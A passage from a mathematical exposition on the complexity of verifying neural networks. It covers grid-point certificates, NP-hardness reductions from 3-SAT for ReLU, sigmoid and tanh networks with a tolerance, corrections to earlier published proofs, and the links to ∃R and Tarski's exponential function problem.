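We also have to compute σ(z) to p binary digits in time polynomial in p and the length of z. We only need to handle z ≥ 0, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

If z is larger than p, then σ(z) differs from 1 by less than e⁻ᵖ, which is below 2⁻ᵖ, so 1 is accurate enough. This shortcut matters because a short description can produce a huge z, and the number of series terms would otherwise grow with z itself rather than with the number of digits in z.

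If z is at most p, we can use the series

e⁻ᶻ = 1 − z + z²/2! − z³/3! + …

After 4p terms the remaining error is at most p⁴ᵖ/(4p)!, which is below 2⁻²ᵖ. Each term is a fraction of polynomial length. The last step computes σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This division doesn't enlarge the error, because the slope of 1/(1 + u) is at most 1 in absolute value for u ≥ 0. For 32 digits, the method needs at most 128 terms per node. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, the same method computes tanh if σ is computed to one more digit.

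So the check runs in polynomial time for networks that use any combination of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, including networks for which nobody knows whether exact reachability is decidable.

### What was wrong with the 2018 argument

Ruan and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different argument, which doesn't work. They guess which input coordinates have to change and in what order, then apply a one-dimensional search to these coordinates, from the last to the first. The search evaluates the function at more and more points and uses K to bound its values between them. They argue that each search takes polynomial time, so the whole procedure does too.

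But the searches are nested. To evaluate the outermost function at a single value of x₁, the algorithm must first find the best x₂ for that value, which requires finding the best x₃ for each x₂ it tries, and so on. If one search takes s evaluations, n nested searches take about sⁿ. Guessing the order of the coordinates doesn't change this, and guessing a subset helps only if few coordinates matter.

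Running the searches one after another would take only about ns evaluations, but it can miss the maximum. Consider

N(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 2|x₁ − x₂|

on the unit square, starting from (0, 0). ReLU nodes can compute this function because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Changing x₁ alone gives −x₁, and changing x₂ alone gives −2x₂, so neither search leaves the starting point, where the output is 0. At (1, 1) the output is 1.

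Even with a single coordinate, the claimed bound isn't polynomial in the number of bits in the input. Until the search stops, each new point is at least ε/K away from its neighbours, so an interval of length 1 holds at most about K/ε points. This bound is linear in the length of the interval, as Ruan and colleagues say, but it also grows with 1/ε, which is exponential in the number of bits of ε. If the function is flat and the search uses K = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻³, it needs 2²⁹ pieces, or about 540 million evaluations. For ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which takes about a hundred bits to write, it would need more than 10³⁰ evaluations.

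The repair is to guess the values of the coordinates as well. No search remains after that, and the cost is one evaluation.

### The general theorem

Networks are a special case of a result that was already available in 2012. Gao and colleagues prove that their δ-decision problem is in NP for formulas of the kind "some x in this bounded box satisfies these inequalities", if the functions in them are computable in polynomial time. For a function f on the unit cube, this means two things:

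- There is a polynomial m such that inputs closer than 2^(−m(i)) have outputs closer than 2⁻ⁱ.
- An algorithm computes f(d) with an error of at most 2⁻ⁱ, in time polynomial in i and the length of d, for every input d with finitely many binary digits.

The first condition plays the role of the Lipschitz constant, and the second plays the role of the approximate evaluation. Polynomials, absolute values, maxima, the exponential function and the sine all satisfy both conditions. The theorem also covers formulas in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate. Each alternation moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP and coNP.

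The companion paper by Gao and colleagues proves the NP result with an explicit grid. The formulas contain equations f = 0, which a tolerance relaxes to |f| ≤ δ. The grid is fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point. The check computes f at a grid point with an error below δ/8 and accepts if the result is below δ/2 in absolute value. If it accepts, |f| is below 5δ/8 at that point, which is within the tolerance. If it rejects every grid point, |f| is at least 3δ/8 on the grid and more than δ/8 everywhere else, so the equation f = 0 has no solution.

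Gao and colleagues construct computable functions for which the question becomes undecidable if the variables are unbounded, even for formulas whose truth a tolerance can't affect.

The theorem also assumes that one polynomial bounds the evaluation time of every function in the class. Gao and colleagues point out that it isn't enough for the basic building blocks to be easy to evaluate, because the time needed to evaluate a composition can grow exponentially with the number of functions composed. A family of networks of unlimited depth is such a case, so the theorem applies only once we bound how errors grow through the layers, as the calculation with K₁ to K_L above does.

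Bournez and colleagues work directly with deep networks and prove membership in NP for a wide range of activations. Their check also evaluates the network to within a quarter of the tolerance. But their argument that a short input suffices has a gap, because it replaces the smooth network with a ReLU network, while the lemma they cite replaces ReLU layers with smooth ones. For ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the grid point closes this gap because it bounds the length of the input without replacing the network.

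### Proofs of safety

A certifier usually hopes the answer is no, but the grid gives no short proof of that. A low output at one grid point is little evidence about the outputs at the others, and a list of every grid point for the image example would have 2²⁴³⁰⁴ entries.

Certifying safety is a coNP problem, and Bournez and colleagues show that the exact version is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks with four nodes per layer. If every safe network had a short, quickly checkable proof of safety, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers consider unlikely. The tolerance doesn't change this as long as the problem stays NP-hard with a gap of ε between yes-instances and no-instances. A short proof for every no-instance would then give a short proof for every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula.

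For many networks, a no-answer also has a short proof. For example, no input in the unit cube is further than 1/2 from the cube's centre c, so the output never exceeds N(c) + K/2. In the toy network this bound is 2 + 2 = 4, so a single evaluation is enough to prove that the output never reaches 4.1. The answer for t = 3 is also no, but the bound is too weak to prove it.

### Finding both ends of the range

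With a solver for NP problems, we can find the largest output M to within ε by bisection. We start with an interval of length R that contains M and ask the approximate reachability question for its midpoint, with tolerance ε/4. If the answer is no, M is below the midpoint, and if it is yes, M is at least the midpoint minus ε/4. We keep the part of the interval that can still contain M and repeat. Each question roughly halves the interval, and the overlaps add at most ε/2 to its final length. After log₂(R/ε) + 1 questions, rounded up, the interval is no longer than ε. The same procedure applied to −N finds the smallest output.

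For a confidence between 0 and 1 and ε = 10⁻³, this takes 11 questions for each end of the range. If no interval is known in advance, evaluating the network at the centre of the unit cube gives an interval of length K. For K = 10⁶ and the same ε, each end takes 31 questions.

The solver needs a question with one correct answer, even in the grey zone. We can ask whether some grid point has a *computed* value above a given level. This is an ordinary NP problem, because a fixed program determines the computed values.

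Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, study the task of finding both ends at once. Their networks map the unit cube into the interval from 0 to 1. The activation must be nondecreasing with a finite limit on each side, or allow the construction of such a function. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. If the true range is [l, u], the task is to find an interval [a, b] with

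[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [a, b] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

They prove a dichotomy:

- For δ ≥ 1/2 the task is trivial, because a = b = 1/2 is always a correct answer.
- For δ < 1/2 it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.
- For δ < 1/2 it also lies in a class they call Δ₂, provided that the network runs in polynomial time and the inputs have finite precision.

The paper defines Δ₂ as the problems that belong to both Σ₂ and Π₂, the classes on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In a Σ₂ problem, the question is whether some u₁ exists such that a quick check succeeds for every u₂. A Π₂ problem has the two quantifiers in the opposite order. The proof expresses "the range is [a, b]" as "some x and y have outputs a and b, and every z has an output between them". Since z doesn't depend on x and y, the quantifiers can come in either order.

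Bisection gives a tighter upper bound. It needs only polynomially many NP questions, which puts the problem in the class most textbooks call Δ₂, contained in both Σ₂ and Π₂. Bisection also works for real-valued inputs, because the Lipschitz constant removes the need to assume finite precision.

Wang and colleagues conclude that range approximation is strictly harder than NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP isn't contained in NP. This is consistent with approximate reachability being in NP, because an approximate range shows both whether some input gives a high output and whether all inputs do, while approximate reachability is only about whether some input does. The practical difference is small, since a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for approximating the range.

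### Networks applied to their own output

The certificate stays short because the number of digits grows only in proportion to the depth. This argument fails when a short description specifies a very large depth. Suppose a network maps the unit cube to itself and we apply it T times, feeding each output back in as the next input, as when a controller acts repeatedly on a system. If one application multiplies distances by up to K, then T applications multiply them by up to Kᵀ, and the grid point needs about T log₂ K bits per coordinate.

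For a hundred steps and K = 4, this adds only about 200 bits. But T = 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 bits to write in binary, and the grid point then needs about 2¹⁰¹ bits per coordinate. The certificate's length is polynomial in T, so it can be exponential in the number of bits used to write T.

Bournez and colleagues prove that no other certificate can avoid this in general. They build ReLU networks with four nodes per layer that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One coordinate of the input stores part of the machine's memory as a number in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. When the machine moves along its memory, the network multiplies a coordinate by 4 and removes the leading digit. The digit in position k of the input can therefore determine what happens around step k, even if it barely affects the number's value.

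Most points of the unit cube have a forbidden digit, 0 or 2, in their base-4 expansions, so another coordinate acts as an alarm. It starts at 0, rises as soon as the machine reaches a forbidden digit, and never falls. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Its first digit after the point is 0, so the alarm rises to 1/2 in the first step and the input can never count as accepted.

The difficulty then depends on how the question states the number of steps. The exact question asks whether some input reaches a target region within T steps, and the tolerant one asks for the smallest output over all inputs and all steps up to T, with an error below 1/4:

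| Limit on the number of steps | Exact question | Tolerant question |
|---|---|---|
| T written as T strokes | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| T written in binary | NEXP-complete | NEXP-hard |
| No limit | undecidable | undecidable |

NEXP is like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The two classes have been proven different, so the tolerant question with T in binary is outside NP, whereas most separations in this area are only conjectured.

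A generous tolerance doesn't help, which is easiest to see when the number of steps has no limit. If the network starts on a single input that correctly encodes a machine and its memory, it simulates the machine exactly, and a few more nodes can output 0 when the machine has accepted and 1 otherwise. The smallest output over all steps is 0 if the machine ever accepts and 1 if it never does. Any estimate of that minimum with an error below 1/4 would therefore decide whether the machine accepts, which no algorithm can do for all machines. Bournez and colleagues only outline the argument for the NEXP case, which is more delicate because the input can vary and a slightly wrong input at first raises the alarm signal only slightly.

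For smooth activations, the tolerant question is NP-complete when T is written in unary, but it is an open question whether it is NEXP-hard when T is written in binary. To imitate the ReLU network closely enough for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a smooth network would need errors so small that their digits would not fit into a network of polynomial size.

These constructions rely on repeated multiplication by 4. Bournez and colleagues believe that the question with a time limit becomes easier if the network never increases distances, and a short argument supports this for the tolerant version. With K ≤ 1, a grid point with about log₂(2/ε) bits per coordinate is enough for any T. Rounding errors add up to at most T times the error of one step, so log₂ T more bits keep the total small. The check still runs for T steps, which may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory. The question is therefore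 in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. PSPACE lies inside NEXP, and most researchers believe it is smaller.

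## Why the problem stays NP-hard with a tolerance

A grid point is a short proof of a yes-answer, but finding the right one may take exponential time. To show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem unless P = NP, we translate 3-SAT formulas into networks. With a tolerance, the translation must also keep these networks out of the grey zone, so a *gap* of more than ε must separate the largest outputs for satisfiable formulas from those for unsatisfiable ones.

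Keeping a gap takes some care because network inputs are real numbers. A variable in 3-SAT is either true or false, but an input can also be 1/2, which may count as half true. The 2017 reduction by Katz and colleagues has this problem. It represents ¬X by 1 − x, and a clause whose literals have the values p, q and r by

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

This is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. But if every input is 1/2, then every literal is 1/2, the literals in every clause add up to 1.5, and every clause gets the value 1, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with an extra output for each variable, ReLU(e − x) + ReLU(x + e − 1), which had to lie between 0 and a small constant e. As Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, it lies there for every x between 0 and 1,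 so the condition excludes nothing. (Katz and colleagues corrected this in a longer version of their paper.)

Sälzer and Lange's own repair adds the output |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and requires it to be exactly 0, which happens only for x = 0 and x = 1. This proves that the exact question is NP-hard, but a tolerance can still break the reduction. Take the formula with all eight clauses that contain each of X₁, X₂ and X₃ once, from (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) to (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃). It is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes exactly one clause false. At the input (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), the clause (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) has value 3/4 and the other seven have value 1, so the total is 7.75 instead of the required 8, and the extra outputs are −1/4 instead of 0. If we relax every condition by ε = 1/4, this input meets them all.

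The reduction still works for ε < 1/4. Every input must be within ε of 0 or 1, so a clause that is false after rounding has a value of at most 3ε. The relaxed condition on the total requires each clause to have a value of at least 1 − ε. Since 3ε < 1 − ε when ε < 1/4, every clause must be true after rounding.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Wurm gives a cleaner construction, with a single output and no conditions on the inputs. Each variable Xᵢ gets one input xᵢ, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The first hidden layer computes a value for each of the two literals:

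pos(xᵢ) = 2ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2) − 2ReLU(xᵢ − 1)

neg(xᵢ) = 2ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) − 2ReLU(−xᵢ)

The value of Xᵢ is 0 up to xᵢ = 1/2, then rises to 1 at xᵢ = 1 and stays there. The value of ¬Xᵢ is 1 up to xᵢ = 0, then falls to 0 at xᵢ = 1/2 and stays there. Both are 0 at xᵢ = 1/2, so an undecided input makes neither literal true.

The second hidden layer handles the clauses. For each clause C, let s be the sum of its three literal values. The clause's value is

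ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1),

which is s if s is at most 1, and 1 otherwise. The output N(x) is the sum of these values over all clauses. For n variables and m clauses, this takes 4n + 2m ReLU nodes and one output node. On the unit cube, the terms ReLU(xᵢ − 1) and ReLU(−xᵢ) are always 0, so we can leave them out and use only 2n + 2m ReLU nodes.

If every input is 0 or 1, a true literal has the value 1 and a false one the value 0. A clause then has the value 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if not, so N counts the satisfied clauses.

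We also have to show that no input gives a higher output than the Boolean input it rounds to. Given any input x, we round each coordinate to 1 if it is above 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. If a clause is false at the rounded input, all three of its literals are false there. For a false literal Xᵢ, xᵢ ≤ 1/2, so pos(xᵢ) = 0. For a false literal ¬Xᵢ, xᵢ > 1/2, so neg(xᵢ) = 0. The clause's value at x is therefore also 0. Every other clause has a value of at most 1, so N(x) is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies.

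This gives the largest output:

- If the formula is satisfiable, M = m.
- If it is unsatisfiable, every Boolean input misses at least one clause, so M ≤ m − 1.

With t = m, the gap is large enough for any ε < 1. An algorithm for approximate reachability with ε = 1/2 would therefore decide 3-SAT, so the problem is NP-hard. By the grid-point certificate, it is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Since ε is fixed, the hardness doesn't come from asking for many digits of accuracy. For larger ε, we can widen the gap by multiplying the output weights by a constant. If we add one more node, ReLU(N − (m − 1)), the largest output is exactly 1 when the formula is satisfiable and exactly 0 when it isn't, so the gap is as wide as the whole output range.

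The gap also confirms that, unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety even with a tolerance.

For the formula with all eight clauses, N is 7 at every corner of the cube. Between the corners (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) it is 6 + |2x₃ − 1|, which falls to 6 halfway, and at the centre of the cube it is 0. The threshold is 8. With ε = 1/2, the algorithm must answer no because 7 is less than 8 − 1/2 = 7.5.

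If we now delete the clause (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃), which is false only when all three variables are true, the input (1, 1, 1) satisfies all seven remaining clauses and gives an output of 7. The largest output was already 7 before the deletion, but the threshold has dropped from 8 to 7 with the number of clauses, so the algorithm must now answer yes.

Each clause's contribution must be limited to 1, because otherwise a clause with three true literals would add 3 to the total and could make up for a false clause. In the eight-clause formula, every assignment makes three literals true, and each appears in four clauses, so without the limit the total would be 12 at every corner, above the threshold of 8.

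### The 2018 reduction and its repair

Ruan and colleagues also start from 3-SAT, but their network looks for the worst clause instead of counting the satisfied ones. An input of 1 means true and −1 means false. The literals Xᵢ and ¬Xᵢ have the values ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ), and a clause has the value c = ReLU(s), where s is again the sum of its three literal values. The final output is

w(x) = max(−c₁, …, −cₘ),

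the negative of the smallest clause value. It is never positive, and it is 0 whenever some clause has the value 0.

Ruan and colleagues claim that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w cannot reach 0. They confuse "some assignment satisfies the formula" with "every assignment satisfies it". The formula (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) is satisfiable, but w is 0 at (−1, −1, −1), where all three literals are false. In fact, w reaches 0 for every formula, because all literal values are 0 when all inputs are 0, so no formula would be satisfiable by their criterion.

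The zero input also breaks their rounding argument. They round nonnegative inputs to 1 and negative ones to −1, and claim that w is 0 at the original input exactly when it is 0 at the rounded one. For (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃), w is 0 at (0, 0, 0) but −3 at the rounded input (1, 1, 1).

The correct criterion is that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w can be *negative*. If w(x) < 0, every clause has a positive value, so at least one of its literals has a positive value. Setting Xᵢ to true if xᵢ > 0 and false otherwise makes every such literal true, so every clause is satisfied. Conversely, a satisfying assignment gives an input of 1s and −1s at which every clause has at least one literal with the value 1, so w ≤ −1.

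The minimum of w on the box from −1 to 1 is therefore at most −1 if the formula is satisfiable and exactly 0 if it is not. Because these values differ by at least 1, finding the lower end of the output range with an error below 1/2 is enough to decide 3-SAT. For a threshold question, we can use −w with t = 1 and any ε < 1. The repair also needs the corrected, two-sided definition of the output range, because [0, 0] satisfies the printed definition for every formula.

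Sälzer and Lange reject this reduction for a different reason. They argue that it interprets numbers by their sign, but the signs of two numbers don't always determine the sign of their sum. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but 2 + (−3) is negative and 2 + (−1) is positive. The printed network avoids this problem because its first layer replaces all negative numbers. Each clause then adds three nonnegative numbers, and their sum is positive exactly when at least one of them is.

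Ruan and colleagues define their problem for inputs between 0 and 1, so the network also needs the substitution xᵢ → 2xᵢ − 1. The literal values then become ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) and ReLU(1 − 2xᵢ). On the unit cube, these are the same as in Wurm's network. The two constructions differ only in how they combine the clauses.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks

A smooth network can't reproduce the corners of a ReLU function exactly, but the gap leaves room for error. Suppose we replace every ReLU node in Wurm's hidden layers by a smooth function that differs from ReLU by at most η on all the values that can occur. The errors then add up as follows:

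- A literal combines two of these functions with weights 2 and −2, so it is off by at most 4η.
- The sum of three literals is off by at most 12η.
- Limiting the sum to values between 0 and 1 doesn't enlarge this error, but the two functions that do it add up to 2η, so a clause is off by at most 14η.
- The output is off by at most 14mη.

With η = 1/(56m), the output error is at most 1/4. The largest output is then at least m − 1/4 for a satisfiable formula and at most m − 3/4 for an unsatisfiable one, which leaves a gap of 1/2. For a formula with m = 8 clauses, η is about 0.002. The number of digits in η grows only with the logarithm of m.

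Bournez and colleagues give a general method for replacing ReLU nodes in this way. They first rewrite the ReLU network so that each layer changes one of k stored values and copies the rest. They then imitate each layer with a smooth layer that has k neurons for the copying and two more for the ReLU. A neuron copies a value by using a nearly straight part of its activation function. For example, tanh(hx)/h is close to x when h is small. With h = 0.01, the error is below 0.00004 for x between −1 and 1. For the ReLU itself, they use approximations from earlier work.

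Their error budget is explicit. Let the network have L layers, let Kᵢ ≥ 1 bound how much layer i multiplies errors, and let K′ be the corresponding bound for the final affine map. To keep the total error below β, layer i may add an error of at most

β / ((L + 1) · K′ · Kᵢ₊₁ · … · K_L).

Later layers multiply this error by at most K′ · Kᵢ₊₁ · … · K_L, so each layer adds at most β/(L + 1) to the error in the final output.

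For the δ/2δ wording of the problem, the reduction builds a smooth network within δ/4 of the original, enlarges the target region by δ, and sets the tolerance of the new question to δ/4. For Wurm's network and δ = 0.4, the smooth network is within 0.1 of the original, and the new target is an output of at least m − 0.4, with tolerance 0.1. The answer must then be yes if some output reaches m − 0.5, and no if every output is below m − 0.6. A satisfiable formula gives an output of at least m − 0.1, and an unsatisfiable one never gives more than m − 0.9, so the answer is yes exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

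From this, Bournez and colleagues conclude that tolerant verification is NP-complete even if no layer has more than six neurons. The result covers sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, including GELU, Swish, softplus and arctan. The argument for the six-neuron limit is weaker than the rest. It starts from their simulation of a Turing machine with four neurons per layer, rather than from Wurm's network, and they say that this simulation has a constant gap. But they prove only that the alarm coordinate becomes positive after a forbidden digit, with no lower bound on its size. If a coordinate is 10⁻⁹ below 1/4, for example, its first base-4 digit is a forbidden 0, but the alarm rises only to 4 × 10⁻⁹ in the first step. Later steps may raise it further, but Bournez and colleagues don't show that this always happens. Starting from Wurm's network avoids this difficulty, but then the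 layers grow with the formula.

For sigmoid networks there is also a direct construction that doesn't approximate ReLU at all. Give the literals the values

pos(xᵢ) = σ(20(xᵢ − 3/4)) and neg(xᵢ) = σ(20(1/4 − xᵢ)),

and give a clause with literal sum s the value σ(20(s − 1/2)). The output is again the sum over all clauses. At a Boolean input, a true literal has the value σ(5) ≈ 0.993, so a satisfied clause has a value of at least 0.9999. At any input in the unit cube, a literal that is false after rounding has a value of at most σ(−5) ≈ 0.007. A clause with three such literals has a value of at most 0.0001, and no clause ever exceeds 1.

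For a formula with a thousand clauses, the largest output is therefore at least 999.9 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 999.0001 if it isn't. For longer formulas, the factor 20 has to grow, but only in proportion to the logarithm of m. Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, so the same network works with tanh after a change of weights and biases. So approximate reachability is NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh networks too, even with two hidden layers.

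### How simple the hard networks can be

For the exact question, Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer is enough. Their network has one output, its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

N(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ_C ReLU(1 − s_C),

where s_C is the sum of the literal values in clause C, with xᵢ for Xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ for ¬Xᵢ. Each absolute value takes two ReLU nodes, so there are 2n + m in total. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches this value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is 0 only if every s_C is at least 1. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

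Sälzer and Lange don't consider a tolerance, but their network has a gap. Let dᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The first sum is then n/2 − Σdᵢ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, some clause is false at the rounded input. Each of its literals has the value dᵢ for its own variable i, so the clause subtracts at least 1 minus the sum of these three distances. If the three variables are different, the sum is at most Σdᵢ, and

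N(x) ≤ n/2 − Σdᵢ − (1 − Σdᵢ) = n/2 − 1.

Moving the inputs away from 0 and 1 therefore loses at least as much in the first sum as it gains in that clause. The gap is 1, as in Wurm's network. The eight-clause formula gives a network with 14 ReLU nodes, a target of 1.5 and a largest output of 0.5.

The gap shrinks if a clause may repeat a variable. An example is the unsatisfiable formula (X ∨ X ∨ X) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬X ∨ ¬X). At x = 1/3, the literals of the first clause add up to 1 and those of the second to 2, so neither clause subtracts anything. The output is then 1/6, which is 1/3 below the target of 1/2. No unsatisfiable formula has a smaller gap, because a false clause can count the same distance at most three times. One hidden layer and one output are therefore enough for NP-hardness with a tolerance as well.

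Another of their constructions gives each ReLU node only one input with a nonzero weight. The network outputs s_C for every clause C and the sum of |xᵢ − 1/2| − 1/2 over all variables. Each s_C must be at least 1, and the sum must be 0. As printed, the reduction fails because the inputs are unbounded and the terms of the sum can cancel. For example, x₁ = 3/2 contributes 1/2 and x₂ = 1/2 contributes −1/2. If we restrict the inputs to the unit cube, every term is at most 0, so the terms cannot cancel. If each clause also has three different variables, the reduction works for any tolerance ε below 1/2, because a false clause has s_C ≤ ε but the constraint requires at least 1 − ε.

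Sälzer and Lange also claim that exact reachability is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive fractions c and d. Their construction needs eight layers, two inputs per variable and 2n + 1 outputs, each of which must equal a given number.

The printed clause gadget has a sign error, which is easiest to see for c = d = 1. The gadget takes three literals p, q and r, encoded as −1 for true and 0 for false, and computes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). A clause with one true literal then gives 1 − ReLU(2) = −1 instead of 1, so the network never reaches its target. Adding one node per literal to multiply its value by −c corrects the sign for all c and d.

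After this correction, the construction also tolerates errors. For c = d = 1, the output conditions force one of each variable's two inputs to be close to 1 or −1, and the other to be close to the negative of the first. If we relax every condition by ε < 1/2, a false literal adds at most ε to its clause. A false clause then totals at most 3ε but needs at least 1 − ε, so the reduction works for every ε < 1/4. Other values of c and d change this limit, but it doesn't shrink as the formula grows, because each error passes through a fixed number of layers and each clause has only three literals.

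## The exact question, activation by activation

With a positive tolerance, reachability is NP-complete for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. With zero tolerance, the activation function matters. An exact algorithm has to distinguish a largest output M that equals the threshold t from one slightly below it, so its difficulty depends largely on how close M can come to t without reaching it. This gap can be extremely small for polynomial activations but not for ReLU. For sigmoid and tanh, a computable positive lower bound on the gap would solve a famous problem in logic.

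### ReLU networks

The grid-point certificate doesn't work directly with tolerance zero, because the only inputs that reach t may lie between grid points. Sälzer and Lange therefore guess something else, namely which ReLU nodes are active. The procedure has four steps:

1. Guess for each ReLU node whether it is active or inactive.
2. Replace the active nodes by the identity and the inactive ones by the constant 0, which turns the network into a single affine map.
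3. Write down a linear program with the conditions that define X, the condition that the output is at least t, and one condition per node. The number entering a node must be at least 0 if the node is active and at most 0 if it is inactive.
4. Solve the linear program and accept if it has a solution.

If some x in X reaches t, the guess that matches x gives a solvable program. Conversely, any solution is an input at which the original network and the affine map have the same node values, so the network's output there is at least t.

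The function x₁ − 2|x₁ − x₂| on the unit square, where changing one coordinate at a time got stuck at 0, has two ReLU nodes, with inputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. If we guess that the first is active and the second inactive, then x₁ ≥ x₂ and the output is 2x₂ − x₁. The linear program finds the maximum, 1, at (1, 1). The other three guesses give the same maximum. So the exact answer is yes for t = 1 and no for t = 1 + 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and getting the second answer doesn't require a grid of width 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

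A node whose input is exactly 0 counts as both active and inactive, which is harmless because ReLU gives 0 either way. An activation that jumps, such as the step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise, needs a strict inequality on one side of the jump. Sälzer and Lange give each strict condition its own slack variable and look for a solution where every slack is negative. Minimising the sum of the slacks could fail, because one may stay at 0 while another becomes very negative. Using a single slack for all the conditions avoids this.

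Solvable linear programs with rational coefficients have solutions of polynomial length, so every yes-instance also has a short input that reaches t. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing such an input in 2017 but gave no bound on its length. Wurm points out that all these membership proofs are special cases of a theorem Eduardo Sontag published in 1985. It concerns formulas about real numbers that use addition and comparison but don't multiply variables. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is in NP, and a ReLU network translates into such a formula, with length proportional to the network's size.

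The linear programs also limit how close M can be to t unless the two are equal. If X is bounded, M is the optimal value of one of these programs, so it is a fraction of polynomial length. If the denominators of M and t have at most q and r binary digits, then M and t are either equal or differ by more than 2^−(q+r). If we set ε to this number, no instance lies in the grey zone, and the approximate question has the same answer as the exact one. Since ε takes only about q + r bits to write, the grid-point argument gives a second proof that exact reachability is in NP. For ReLU networks, both exact and approximate reachability are NP-complete.

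Only the search for the right combination of active and inactive ReLU nodes can take exponential time. If the number of ReLU nodes is bounded, so is the number of combinations, and Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is then in P. A network with ten ReLU nodes gives 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has.

### Polynomial activations

In *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2023) classified the exact question by activation function. It is NP-complete for every piecewise linear activation with rational coefficients that isn't linear, and NP-hard for almost every other practical activation. It is ∃R-complete for every non-linear polynomial and ∃R-hard for the exponential function and various sigmoidal functions.

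For polynomial activations, exact reachability is in ∃R. We introduce a variable for each node's value and write a polynomial equation that links it to the previous layer. The network reaches t exactly when these equations, together with the conditions on the inputs and output, have a real solution.

For hardness, a convenient starting point is a problem that Wurm's 2026 paper also uses. Its variables lie between 1/2 and 2, and each condition has the form a + b = c or ab = 1. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃R-complete. A network can handle the sums with its weights, so it only needs a way to multiply. If the activation is x², this follows from

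ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2.

Other polynomials can produce squares. For f(x) = x³, the difference f(x + 1) − f(x) is 3x² + 3x + 1, and removing the linear part leaves 3x². For higher degrees, we take differences repeatedly until the degree is 2.

With squares, the short rational witness disappears. The network

N(x) = −(x² − 2)²

on the interval from 0 to 2 has the largest output 0, which it reaches only at √2. For t = 0 the exact answer is yes, but no fraction is a witness. With ε = 0.01, the input 1.4 is good enough, since the output there is −0.0016.

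M can also be extremely close to t. A network that starts from 1/2 and squares it in each of 100 layers produces 2^(−2¹⁰⁰). If the network outputs the negative of this number, it falls short of the threshold 0 by a distance that takes about 10³⁰ bits to write as an ordinary fraction. An ε small enough to replace the exact question would need just as many bits, so the argument that worked for ReLU fails here.

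Whether a tolerance helps depends on the depth. If the number of layers is fixed, the Lipschitz constant on a bounded box has polynomially many bits, so the grid point is a short certificate and approximate reachability is in NP. With unlimited depth, a network can make the tolerance useless by magnifying its output. Suppose a network takes a candidate solution to a system of the above kind and outputs minus the sum of the squared errors. Its largest output is 0 if the system has a solution and negative otherwise. By a standard bound from algebra, if the largest output is negative, it is at most −2^(−2ᵖ), where p grows only polynomially with the length of the system. With p more layers, the network can square 2 repeatedly to get 2^(2ᵖ) and then multiply its output by that. The largest output is then either 0 or at most −1. A tolerance of 1/2 is small enough to distinguish these cases, so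 approximate reachability for deep polynomial networks is still ∃R-hard. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks can't magnify differences this much because the slopes of their activations never exceed 1.

Squares can also come from the specification. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) proves that local robustness of ReLU networks is in coNP if the distance between two images is the largest change in any pixel or the sum of all the changes. Both distances give linear conditions, but the proof fails for the Euclidean distance, which adds up squares. Wurm writes that such distances cross the "presumably large gap" between NP and ∃R.

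For the question of whether any image within a given distance has a different label, this seems too pessimistic. Once we have guessed the active nodes, the images on which a rival label wins form a region with flat faces. Finding the point of this region closest to the original image is a convex problem with a short rational solution, so a violation still has a short certificate. In 2026, Wurm made a similar point about whether a network's output reveals its input: a single convex condition on such a region is far from the full power of ∃R. (As the same paper shows, uncertain weights do bring in that power even without any squares, because a weight multiplies the value it acts on.)

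### The equivalence with Tarski's problem

The open question whether statements about real numbers remain decidable with the exponential function comes from Alfred Tarski. Isac and colleagues connect this question, Tarski's exponential function problem, to neural networks. Their theorem concerns networks with four activations: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and

NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

It says that exact verification of these networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

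One direction is a translation. Suppose we have an algorithm for statements with exp. To verify a network, we write one variable for each node and describe each activation without using its name:

- y = σ(x) becomes (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ.
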